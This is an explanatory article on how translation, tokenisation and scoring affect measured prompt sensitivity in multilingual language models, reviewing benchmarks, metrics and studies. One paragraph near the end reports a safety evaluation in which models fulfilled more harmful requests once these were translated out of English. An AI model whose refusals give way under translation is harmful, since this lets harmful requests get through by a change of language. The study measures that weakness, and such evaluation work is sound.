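# How translation and tokenisation affect prompt sensitivity in multilingual language models

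## How a prompt in another language reaches the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. If a user rewords or reformats a question without changing its meaning, the model's answer may change. Researchers call the degree to which this happens prompt sensitivity. They usually measure it by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, with several equivalent prompts. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across those prompts. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between two versions of the prompt.

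Many benchmarks were first written in English, so a question in Spanish or Bengali has often been translated before it reaches the model. A program called the tokeniser then splits the text into the units that the model reads, and it tends to split other languages into smaller units than English. Two common claims are that prompt sensitivity is worse outside English, and that translation and tokenisation compound it, meaning that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Testing either claim requires knowing where in this process the answer can change.

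### Origins in English

Researchers first measured prompt sensitivity on a large scale in English. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capitals, spaces, separators and the style of list labels. Across 53 classification tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. On a task of classifying passages by type of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

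Those figures come from ranking the permitted answers by probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the generated text began with the expected answer, median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The change in scoring also reversed which format did better on the stereotype task, with the colon format now scoring 61.2% against 33.2%.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied the wording of instructions rather than their formatting. They had a model write paraphrases of each instruction, removed the faulty ones by hand, and ran 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Rankings also changed. One model came first on a task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. They tested each instruction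 on only 100 examples, so differences of a few points may be noise, but differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of such variation to probability scoring and rigid answer matching rather than to the models themselves. It tested seven models, some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates. Variation fell substantially when a second language model judged whether each answer was correct. This objection matters more outside English because rigid scoring can fail in more ways there.

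Research on other languages came later, and there is still less of it. A 2025 survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, *Consistency in Language Models*, found that the overwhelming majority of studies on whether models answer consistently used English. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) translated English prompt templates into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba, and found models that, on particular kinds of instruction, were stable in some languages and brittle in others.

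### Translating the question

An invented item in the style of a school science benchmark has the instruction "Answer with the letter of the correct option", the question "What do plants need to make food?" and the options "light", "sand", "smoke" and "salt". To ask it in Spanish, an evaluator must translate all three parts and make choices that do not arise in English. The instruction can begin with the familiar *responde* or the formal *responda*. "Food" can become *alimento* or *comida*, though *comida* also suggests a meal. "Light" can become *luz* or *la luz*. Most of these choices are harmless to a Spanish reader, but each gives the model a different string of text. The translator may also introduce a fault that the original did not have (a translation error), or keep or correct one that it did (a source flaw).

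The evaluator can also translate the question and leave the instruction in English. The effect of the instruction's language depends on the model. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) tested several models on the same Korean exam questions with English and Korean instructions. On the Redux set, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 75.8% with English instructions and 76.2% with Korean ones, while EXAONE Deep 32B fell from 58.3% to 56.2%. The Llama 4 models lost the most with Korean instructions. Size alone cannot explain their losses, because Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, lost only 0.3 points.

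In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the instruction language changed the scores of the three leading systems by less than one point. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, lost about six points when Italian instructions accompanied German, Spanish and French texts. English instructions did not improve its scores, and they increased its bias towards the first option on the list from 10.6 to 17.6 percentage points. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that English system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, reduced accuracy marginally but made it vary significantly more across languages.

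An instruction may be impossible to translate fully into some languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) covers 101 languages but has no full translation of its prompt, "The following is a sentence in [Language]", for 14 of them. It uses a shorter statement that names the language for twelve of these, and an attested phrase for Egyptian and Phrygian. A comparison across all 101 languages therefore also compares slightly different prompts.

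### Cutting the text into tokens

The model receives the Spanish text as a sequence of tokens, each identified by a number in the model's vocabulary. Most current tokenisers split text into subwords, which range from single characters to whole words. A common way to choose subwords is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and a sample of text. It repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

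Suppose the sample contains "light" six times, "night" five times, and the Spanish words *luz* (light) and *noche* (night) once each. The starting vocabulary is the eleven letters that occur in these words. If ties go to the leftmost pair, the first five merges are as follows.

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + g | 11 | ig |
| 2 | ig + h | 11 | igh |
| 3 | igh + t | 11 | ight |
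| 4 | l + ight | 6 | light |
| 5 | n + ight | 5 | night |

"Light" and "night" are now one token each. *Luz* still takes three tokens and *noche* five, because their letter pairs were too rare to be merged. Fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word, is 1 for the two English words and 4 for the two Spanish ones. The merges also help English words outside the sample, such as "tight", which needs only two tokens (*t* and *ight*). The difference comes from how often the words occur in the sample, not from Spanish spelling. If *luz* had occurred six times, *noche* five times and the English words once each, the same number of merges would have made *luz* a single token and left "light" as five single-letter tokens.

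Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, but merges are chosen the same way, so a sample that is mostly English produces mostly English merges. Many tokenisers also start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of letters. In the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Bengali letter takes three, so a Bengali word to which no merges apply can break into more tokens than it has letters.

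The toy vocabulary allows five ways to split "light", from the whole word down to single letters. A tokeniser produces one of them by default, called the canonical tokenisation. A small edit, such as an added article, a capital or a missing space, can change that default split, and so can switching to a model with a different vocabulary. The token sequence that reaches the model may therefore change even when the Spanish question stays the same.

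### Computing probabilities

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question from these probabilities without letting the model write anything. If an option *a* consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ and *q* is the prompt, its log-likelihood is

log P(a | q) = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

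and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Each term is zero or negative, so options with many tokens tend to lose. To compensate, evaluators often divide the sum by the number of characters or tokens, and this can reverse the outcome. Let one option be a single token with probability 0.2, and another be three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The sums are about −1.61 and −1.78, so the single token wins. After division by the number of tokens the values are −1.61 and −0.59, and the longer option wins.

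Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how much such rules matter between languages. They trained one model from scratch on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. Because the default LLaMA tokeniser splits non-English text into smaller pieces, they also built a separate tokeniser for each language, with about five characters per token in both. The two models should therefore not differ in knowledge or in how finely their text is split. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the one-billion-parameter English model still led its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 points on raw log-likelihood. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters widened the lead to 5.9 points, and dividing it by the number of tokens widened the lead to 8.0.

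When the same two models generated their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The choice of scoring method alone can therefore produce or remove an eight-point gap between languages. The near-tie does not prove that the two models contain the same knowledge, because accuracy was about half what it was with probability scoring and the Spanish model was trained on machine-translated text. Janeiro and colleagues also found that leaving English labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" around non-English text lowers the probability the model assigns to the first tokens of the answer, so failing to translate the labels changes the measurement.

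### Generating, parsing and scoring the answer

With most commercial systems, the evaluator lets the model write an answer and then extracts the choice from the text. The model may reply in English, or write out *luz* where the evaluator expected a letter. If sampling is random, the same prompt can also yield different answers on different runs, so the evaluator needs repeated runs to estimate how much of a difference between languages is due to chance.

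The extraction step, known as parsing, can also introduce errors. Russian tests label their options А, Б, В, Г, and the third label looks like the Latin letter B. A parser that treats the two letters as the same would record the third option as the second.

Number formats cause similar problems. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, a benchmark of 250 maths problems in English and ten other languages. One widely used parser for MGSM answers deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point. If a model correctly answers two thousand but writes it in the continental style, as 2.000, the parser reads it as 2 and the answer is marked wrong. Replacing the parser, without changing the questions, raised GPT-5's accuracy in French from 80.0% to 90.0%. It also raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, from 45.2% to 86.4% in Bengali,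 where the model often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals.

Some evaluators translate the answer back into English before they score it, which adds a second point where translation can alter the result. Others have another language model score the answer, as *Flaw or Artifact?* recommends. This may well remove the brittleness of rigid matching, but the judge also needs a prompt, and its scores can be brittle in their own way outside English. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tried nine ways of prompting four open judges in 27 languages. A prompting strategy that helped with one judge could hurt with another, and scores were less stable in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

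### Three comparisons that look alike

The significance of a changed answer depends on which two prompts an evaluator compares. Comparing a Spanish question, such as *¿Qué necesitan las plantas…?*, with a Spanish paraphrase measures prompt sensitivity in Spanish. Comparing the English question with the Spanish one measures cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answers are correct. Comparing two Spanish translations of the English question, perhaps one by a professional and one by a machine, shows how much the result depends on the translator.

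The effects of language, translation and wording are easy to confuse because any Spanish version of a prompt is only one of many possible translations and wordings. A difference between the English and Spanish scores therefore mixes the effect of the language with the effect of that particular version. Two translations may also differ in meaning. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve the question, but a faulty translation may change it, and a model may then be right to change its answer. Results differ on whether machine translation lowers scores compared with human translation. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), every model scored lower on average with machine translations, while *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found no loss for either of its two models.

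*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) uses one questionnaire, the Political Compass, for all three comparisons. Its 62 statements place respondents on an economic and a social axis. Five models answered the official English, Spanish and French versions, four times each. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 units further right in French than in English, while Qwen-2.5's scores in the two languages differed by only 0.3.

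Levy Yeyati and colleagues then replaced the official Spanish and French texts with new translations by DeepL, a machine translation system, which rendered 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently. Of the 13 original differences between languages that had been robust to the choice of statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. The official translations therefore do not explain the broad pattern. Some individual estimates were much less stable. On the economic axis, Qwen-2.5's Spanish position was 0.3 units left of its French position before retranslation and 1.1 units right of it afterwards. Paraphrasing within each language also preserved the differences between languages but changed the size of some. The questions are about opinions, so the study cannot show whether accuracy on factual questions would be as stable.

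## Measuring how far rewording changes answers in each language

To find out whether a model is more sensitive to rewording in Spanish than in English, an evaluator has to reword the same questions in both languages and compare how often the answers change. Such a test can show a difference between the languages even if the model is equally sensitive to wording in both. The rewordings may change the questions' meaning more in one language, or the model may have learned less about the subject in that language.

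### Writing and checking the prompts

The evaluator starts by writing several versions of each question in each language. The plant question could read *¿Qué necesitan las plantas para fabricar su alimento?* or *¿Qué les hace falta a las plantas para producir su alimento?*, and a Spanish reader would take these as the same question. *¿Qué necesitan las plantas para crecer?* (what do plants need to grow?) is riskier because "sand" becomes a less absurd option, even though "light" is still correct. Writing the versions directly in Spanish is safer than translating English paraphrases, because two English paraphrases can turn into the same Spanish sentence.

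Speakers of the language then compare every version with the original and discard any that change the task. They should do this before they see any model's answers, since it is tempting to reject a version that produced an awkward result. A dozen versions may be enough when only the instructions and layout vary. *Flaw or Artifact?* reports that, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, its 12 templates gave results close to those from more than 100.

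Repeated runs with identical settings show how many answers change by chance, and only changes beyond that level can count as sensitivity to wording. If 6% of answers change between identical runs and 15% change between wordings, roughly nine percentage points are due to the wording. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, removes most of this noise, but the results then apply only to that setting, which may not be how people use the model.

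Paraphrases may not mean exactly the same thing, so a changed answer may be a sensible response to a changed question. One option is to use a looser definition of equivalence. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, count two questions as equivalent if they have the same information-seeking intent and their answers are interchangeable, so "How many calories in a cucumber?" is equivalent to the search query "calories cucumber". They had three large models write versions of 1,000 English factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. Human readers accepted about 95% of the versions in samples of 150 English and 150 Italian ones.

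An automatic check of all six languages accepted about 98% of the English rewordings but only 93% of the Chinese and Japanese ones. In one Chinese rewording, the course of a river had become an academic course, and some rewordings contained the answer. Sensitivity measures compare pairs of rewordings. If faults occur independently, about 4% of English pairs and 14% of Chinese or Japanese pairs contain at least one faulty rewording. These faults alone could therefore produce a sensitivity gap of almost ten points between English and the other two languages.

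The looser definition of equivalence also allows small changes in meaning. "By 1913, how many stars could astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour?" became "Annie Jump Cannon stars classified per hour 1913", which no longer contains "by". The objection is therefore partly right, and it matters most when the quality of the rewordings differs between languages. An evaluator can limit the problem by publishing the share of rewordings rejected in each language and repeating the analysis on only the rewordings that every reader accepted.

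### Spread, flip rate and semantic coherence

Suppose there are N questions and k wordings of each. Let a(i, w) be the model's answer to question i under wording w, and A(w) its accuracy over all questions under that wording. The spread is

spread = max A(w) − min A(w)

and the flip rate between two wordings w and v is

flip(w, v) = (number of questions i for which a(i, w) ≠ a(i, v)) / N

With more than two wordings, the evaluator averages the flip rate over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

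Spread can be zero even when the flip rate is high. Suppose a model answers ten questions, getting questions 1 to 6 right with one wording and questions 3 to 8 right with another. Both wordings score 60%, so the spread is zero, but four answers switch between right and wrong, so the flip rate is at least 40%. Spread is more useful for comparing benchmark scores, and flip rate is more useful to someone who asks a question once and relies on the answer. Spread also tends to grow as the evaluator adds wordings, because each one can set a new maximum or minimum, so a comparison between languages needs the same number of wordings in each.

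For free-text answers, the flip rate requires a decision about whether two different strings give the same answer. Semantic coherence replaces that decision with a degree of similarity. It relies on an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings receive similar vectors. With m questions and n wordings of each, it is

semantic coherence = (1/m) Σᵣ [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(e(aᵣᵢ), e(aᵣⱼ))

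Here aᵣᵢ is the answer to the i-th wording of question r, and e(aᵣᵢ) is its vector. The function cos gives the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. If three answers to one question have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, that question contributes 0.7 to the average. Campese and Lauriola report this average on a scale that goes up to 100.

The formula does not use the correct answer, so a model that repeats the same mistake under every wording gets a perfect score. Two different dates may also have similar vectors, even though at least one must be wrong. Multilingual embedding models such as LaBSE, which Campese and Lauriola used, may represent some languages better than others. A gap of two or three points between Italian and Japanese may therefore come from the embedding model rather than the model under test.

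### Lower accuracy can look like sensitivity

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently for each wording. For any two wordings, the probability that only the first answer is correct is p(1 − p), and the same is true for the second, so the two disagree in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). If the model's accuracy is 90% in English and 60% in Bengali, this probability is 18% in English and 48% in Bengali. Bengali would look more than twice as sensitive, although the model responds to wording by the same rule in both languages.

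The flip rate is a little higher, because a model can also switch between two wrong answers. With four options and errors split evenly among the three wrong ones, the flip rate is 19% at p = 0.9 and 59% at p = 0.6. Spread has the same weakness. The next table gives approximate values for this imaginary model, including the spread that chance alone would produce over ten wordings of 100 questions.

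| Accuracy | Disagreement in correctness between two wordings | Expected spread, ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 9 points |
| 60% | 48% | 15 points |
| 20% | 32% | 12 points |

The last row shows that the effect reverses at low accuracy. Disagreement is highest at 50% accuracy and declines below that, so a language in which the model almost always fails can look stable. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the expected spreads shrink to between three and five points, which is one reason to distrust large spreads from small test sets.

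Real answers are not independent. Some questions are easy under any wording and others are hopeless under all of them, and both kinds reduce disagreement. A model that always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails the rest has no disagreement at all. The value 2p(1 − p) is therefore best used as a yardstick. If D is the observed disagreement in correctness, averaged over all pairs of wordings, then

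κ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

is 1 when correctness never changes and 0 when the wordings behave like independent attempts. Statisticians know this quantity as Fleiss' kappa. Disagreement of 9% at an accuracy of 90% and of 24% at an accuracy of 60% both give κ = 0.5, so on this measure the two languages are equally stable.

The correction can make a considerable difference. For *Flaw or Artifact?*, human annotators marked Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. The kappas were much closer, at 0.77 and 0.67.

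Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers fall into one category, because the expected disagreement is then tiny and a few changed answers can push kappa towards zero. Mehrabi and colleagues found low kappa despite substantial raw agreement when their judges gave high scores to almost everything. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy, raw disagreement and kappa together. Another option is to compare languages only on questions that the model answers equally well in both under the original wording. These questions need to be selected using a separate run, or chance successes will distort the selection.

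### Maths problems with new names and numbers

Much of the evidence that languages differ in robustness comes from maths problems in which a program replaces the names and numbers. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) converted 225 MGSM questions into templates in nine languages. Native speakers reviewed the translations and supplied local names. Each of 12 models then answered five versions of every problem, prompted to reason in English.

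Xu and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are more robust, but they leave two of their models out of this comparison. The table, calculated from the accuracies they report, shows how many points of accuracy five models lost when only the numbers in the original questions were changed.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Amharic | Yoruba | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
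| DeepSeek V3 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.1 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.6 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 10.5 |

For the first three models, accuracy does fall more in Yoruba and Twi than in English, though it falls about as much in Japanese, a high-resource language, as in Yoruba. For the last two models, which were left out, accuracy falls by more points in English than in Amharic, Yoruba or Twi. Low starting accuracy explains part of this. Gemma 3 27B solved only 19.6% of the original problems in Twi, so its accuracy had little room to fall. As a share of starting accuracy, its loss was 23% in Twi and 16% in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, lost a slightly larger share in English than in Twi.

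New numbers change the problem as well as its wording. The arithmetic may be harder, and a model trained on the published question may have memorised its answer but not the variant's. Changing names is much closer to rewording, and on its own it did not necessarily reduce accuracy. When the new names came with an irrelevant extra sentence, average losses ranged from 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.9 for Gemma 3 27B. Losses were larger in some low-resource languages. DeepSeek V3, for example, lost 10.9 points in Twi and 3.2 in English. But an irrelevant sentence is a distraction, and a model that handles distractions badly could still cope well with paraphrases.

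Two similar benchmarks do not support using a language's resource level to predict how far rewording changes answers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) used 100 templates, which native speakers translated and localised into 15 languages, and generated 20 problems from each. Over 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy averaged 3.1 points lower on the generated problems than on the originals. The loss was largest in Russian, at 5.5 points, and smallest in English, at 1.7, but the English estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 4.0). The loss had no detectable relation to resource level or to how much a language's grammar differs from English grammar, although resource level was the strongest language-related predictor of accuracy itself.

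*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* found the largest loss in English. The performance of six open models fell by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish when generated problems replaced the fixed MGSM questions. The fixed and generated problems were not matched one to one, so differences in difficulty may have contributed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that English is the most robust language.

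Enevoldsen and colleagues' figures on answer format support the claim better. Their prompt, which native speakers had translated, told models to put the final number inside a particular mathematical command. Compliance ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi, and any answer without a readable number in the right place counted as wrong. These figures cover only one wording of the instruction, so they don't measure how answers change between wordings. But if nearly a quarter of the answers in a language miss the format, a clearer or more confusing instruction could change the score more than in a language where few do.

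### Reworded questions in six languages

Campese and Lauriola's study addresses the question more directly, because it changed only the wording within each language. They tested 11 open models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. In their main comparison, which used three rewordings of each question in each language, Vietnamese had the highest semantic coherence for five models, English for four and Chinese for two. English never came last, but it was fifth of the six languages for Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose training data is more multilingual than most.

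The gaps between languages were sometimes large. Qwen3 4B scored 56.5 in Vietnamese, 49.1 in English and 46.7 in Italian. Phi4 3.8B, a model of similar size, scored lower in Vietnamese (42.0) than in English (48.0). Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese may help the Qwen3 models because its words do not inflect, so questions and answers vary less in form. They also point out that other models do not show this pattern, so the language alone is unlikely to explain it.

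The ranking of languages also depends on the measure. Campese and Lauriola counted how many of nine rewordings of each question the Qwen3 models answered correctly. A stable model should answer all nine correctly or none. By this standard, Qwen3 235B was most stable in English, Chinese and Japanese, and least stable in Italian, Vietnamese and German. On semantic coherence, however, the same model scored highest in Vietnamese, at 55.1 against 55.0 for English.

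Even the choice of model that writes the rewordings can change the result. Campese and Lauriola's main comparison used rewordings from a single model, Mistral Large 3, and all four Qwen3 models were most coherent in Vietnamese. When they combined rewordings from three models, three of the four Qwen3 models were most coherent in English. (The column headings in the table for this second analysis are shifted by one place, but the discussion makes the intended order clear.) The ranking is weak evidence about the languages because it depends on which models wrote the rewordings.

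Differences in accuracy do not fully account for these results. Across models, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.64 in English but only 0.39 for all languages together. DeepSeek-R1 32B had its highest accuracy (42.9%) and its lowest coherence (38.6) in Vietnamese. The study is evidence against the claim that sensitivity is generally worse outside English, but it covers no language for which training text is truly scarce, so it provides little evidence about Yoruba or Twi.

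### Evidence from other kinds of task

The clearest case of greater sensitivity in English comes from embedding models, which compare texts for search engines and similar systems and do not write answers. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) used a language model to alter the input texts in eight ways, including paraphrase, changes of style or length, and translation. Scores fell by an average of 8.4 points for 11 embedding models on 19 English datasets, and by 2.0 points for nine models on 13 multilingual datasets.

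Much of this gap arises because some of the English datasets were tested on English-only models, which can't handle text translated into other languages. Without the translated texts, the losses were 4.6 points on English data and 2.7 on multilingual data. Four multilingual models were tested on both kinds of data, and without translation they lost 4.4 points on English data and 2.3 on multilingual data. Paraphrasing alone also changed the ranking of models more in English. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same, averaged 0.71 on English datasets and 0.78 on multilingual ones.

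The English and multilingual datasets contain different tasks, so Frank and Afli also used a language model to translate one English set of sentence pairs into German and repeated the test. In this comparison, the fairest in their study, multilingual models lost 7.7 points in English and 6.1 in German, a modest gap. The German translation may already have resembled the altered texts in style, which could make German look more robust than it is.

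Frank and Afli also had annotators rate how well the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Paraphrases averaged 4.07 in English and 4.10 in Spanish. For most kinds of alteration, lower ratings were only weakly associated with larger changes in a text's vector (rank correlation of about −0.2), so poor paraphrases explain only a small part of how far the vectors moved. This result does not apply directly to models that answer questions, for which a small change in meaning can matter more.

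*The Brittle Compass* (Harvan, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) tested the language and completeness of prompts more than their wording. It used English and Slovak prompts to have large models classify Slovak news texts about migration and extract the places people moved from and to. The results were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for extracting places was 0.017 higher with Slovak prompts than with English ones. The differences in the two classification tasks were −0.021 and 0.005, neither distinguishable from zero.

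Some individual scores differ much more between instruction languages than these averages do. With no examples in the prompt, DeepSeek's chat model scored 0.54 with English instructions and 0.29 with Slovak ones on deciding whether an article was about migration, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 with English instructions and 0.89 with Slovak ones on extracting places. Harvan and colleagues ran each condition only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of these differences is noise. Annotators also agreed poorly on which articles were about migration, so the labels for that task are less reliable.

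Harvan and colleagues also deleted parts of the prompt. Without the task description, GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell by 24%, while GPT-4.1's fell by only 1%. Deleting the examples raised GPT-4.1-nano's score from 0.73 to 0.86. These deletions remove information, so the shortened prompts are not equivalent to the original. The results show that a model's response to a Slovak prompt can depend heavily on the prompt's design. They don't show that Slovak is more sensitive than English, because the study had no parallel test on English articles.

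Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured how often models fulfil harmful requests that they should refuse. In a test covering 44 languages, Olmo 3.1 32B fulfilled 2.8% of the original English requests and 10.7% of the translated ones. For Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 0.8% and 3.2%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 6.7% in English to 5.6% after translation. For requests adapted to local circumstances, the rates were 10.8% for Olmo, 1.3% for Gemma and 4.5% for Llama.

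The translated set mixes direct translations, two paraphrases of each, and versions with substituted details. The aggregate rates do not separate these, so they cannot confirm that the paraphrases exposed failures the direct translations missed. They do show that, for some models, stability in English is a poor guide to stability in other languages. In the study's second test, Olmo fulfilled none of the original English requests but 13.7% of their translated versions.

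Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to prompt changes. In the Slovak study, the larger models handled missing instructions better, and Phi4 14B performed more evenly across languages than Phi4 3.8B. But Qwen3's semantic coherence over all languages fell from 49.1 at 80 billion parameters to 46.1 at 235 billion. In MGSM-Pro, new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence together lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 points and that of Gemma 3 27B by 17.6, although the larger model lost a smaller share of its starting accuracy. For GPT-OSS, the drop was 14.7 points at 20 billion parameters and 8.1 at 120 billion.

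### Whether scoring explains the variation

*Flaw or Artifact?* presents evidence that rigid scoring inflates sensitivity, most strikingly for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. With probability scoring, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the generated answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

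The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The study's main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models that were absent from the probability scoring. Some variation also remained under human marking. Annotators marked 300 questions from six benchmarks, and correctness was the same under every template for 73% of them. For the other 27%, at least one of 12 harmless changes turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, though *Flaw or Artifact?* describes the variation as minimal.

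Where answers have a regular form, careful rules can be an alternative to both rigid scoring and a language model judge, provided that the rules fit the language. For the maths benchmark MATH, *Flaw or Artifact?* used a parser that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The parser gave an average ranking correlation of 0.96, the same as the model judge.

All six benchmarks were in English. Rigid scoring probably causes more trouble in other languages, as it did when the MGSM parser misread Bengali numerals. In Marathi, models often don't follow the answer format, and a correct number in the wrong place counts as a mistake. If a new wording changes how often the model follows the format, the score changes even when the model solves the problems equally well. Better scoring could therefore remove some of the extra sensitivity that evaluators find outside English.

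Campese and Lauriola's results suggest that some of it would remain. They had Mistral Large 3 judge the short answers against the correct ones in all six languages, so differences in how the answers were phrased should have mattered little. The Qwen3 models still answered many questions correctly under some of the nine rewordings and incorrectly under others, in English as well as in other languages. Real variation therefore remains under flexible scoring, unless the judge made many inconsistent decisions.

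Judges may well be less consistent outside English. Mehrabi and colleagues tested prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, rather than paraphrases of one prompt. When their judges scored translations, the average correlation between judges' rankings of the strategies was 0.46 for high-resource languages and 0.04 for low-resource ones. The correlation did not fall steadily with resource level, since it was 0.02 for the middle group and 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili. On summaries and question answering, the judges barely agreed even in high-resource languages, so resource level cannot be the whole explanation.

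Translating a judge's instructions into the language of the text raised the average score given by Gemma 3 27B by 0.83 on a scale from 1 to 5, but lowered the average given by Aya Expanse 32B by 0.32. Aya's scores for the same Yoruba texts fell by 2.16. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages, so poor translations may have caused part of the change.

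These judges rated the quality of a text, which is harder than the task in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where Gemini 2.0 Flash only had to decide whether an answer matched a known one. Matching a short answer in Yoruba to a key may be much more reliable than grading a Yoruba translation, but neither study measured this. For a direct test, researchers could ask the same reworded questions in several languages, score every answer with both a rigid parser and a model judge, and have speakers of each language mark a sample by hand. If the parser's scores varied more across rewordings in Marathi than in German but the speakers' marks did not, the extra sensitivity would come from the scoring.

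## Translating the prompts and finding what the errors cost

A fair scoring method doesn't help if translating a question from English changes its answer. An evaluator therefore has to choose how to translate the prompts and roughly estimate how many points a model loses because of any remaining translation errors.

### Human, machine or corrected translation

An evaluator can hire professional translators, use a machine translation system, or have people correct a machine's output. Hiring professionals is the most expensive option and does not guarantee a correct translation. Professional translators produced MGSM, yet Peter and colleagues found several serious errors in its German version. One problem says in English that "every second glass" costs 60% of the price, but the German says *jedes weitere Glas*, which means "every additional glass". Another asks how many girls are not in the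 girl scouts, but the German leaves out the "not".

Correcting machine translations is cheaper, but the amount of correction varies. Global-MMLU, a version of the exam benchmark MMLU in 42 languages, combines Google Translate with human checks. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text.

*MultiLoKo*, from Meta, allows a direct comparison of human and machine translation. Native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about topics of local interest, such as a singer unknown outside Sweden. Human translators and Google Translate then each translated the questions between English and the other 30 languages. The researchers tested 11 models on half of the questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

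The average loss from machine translation ranged from 0.4 points for a model that answered almost nothing correctly to 5.8 points for Llama 3.1 405B. The difference for one model in one language varied far more, from 22 points in favour of the human translation to 10 points in favour of the machine translation. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the machine translations gave higher scores on average across models. Each language had only 250 questions in this test, so chance could explain several points of any one difference, though not 22.

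*MultiLoKo* suggests that poor machine translation may have made some questions unanswerable. The scoring may also contribute to the loss, because a model would lose a point for a correct answer if the reference answer were badly translated, even if the question were clear. Since mmPISA-bench found no loss from machine translation, the effect probably depends on the material and the translation system.

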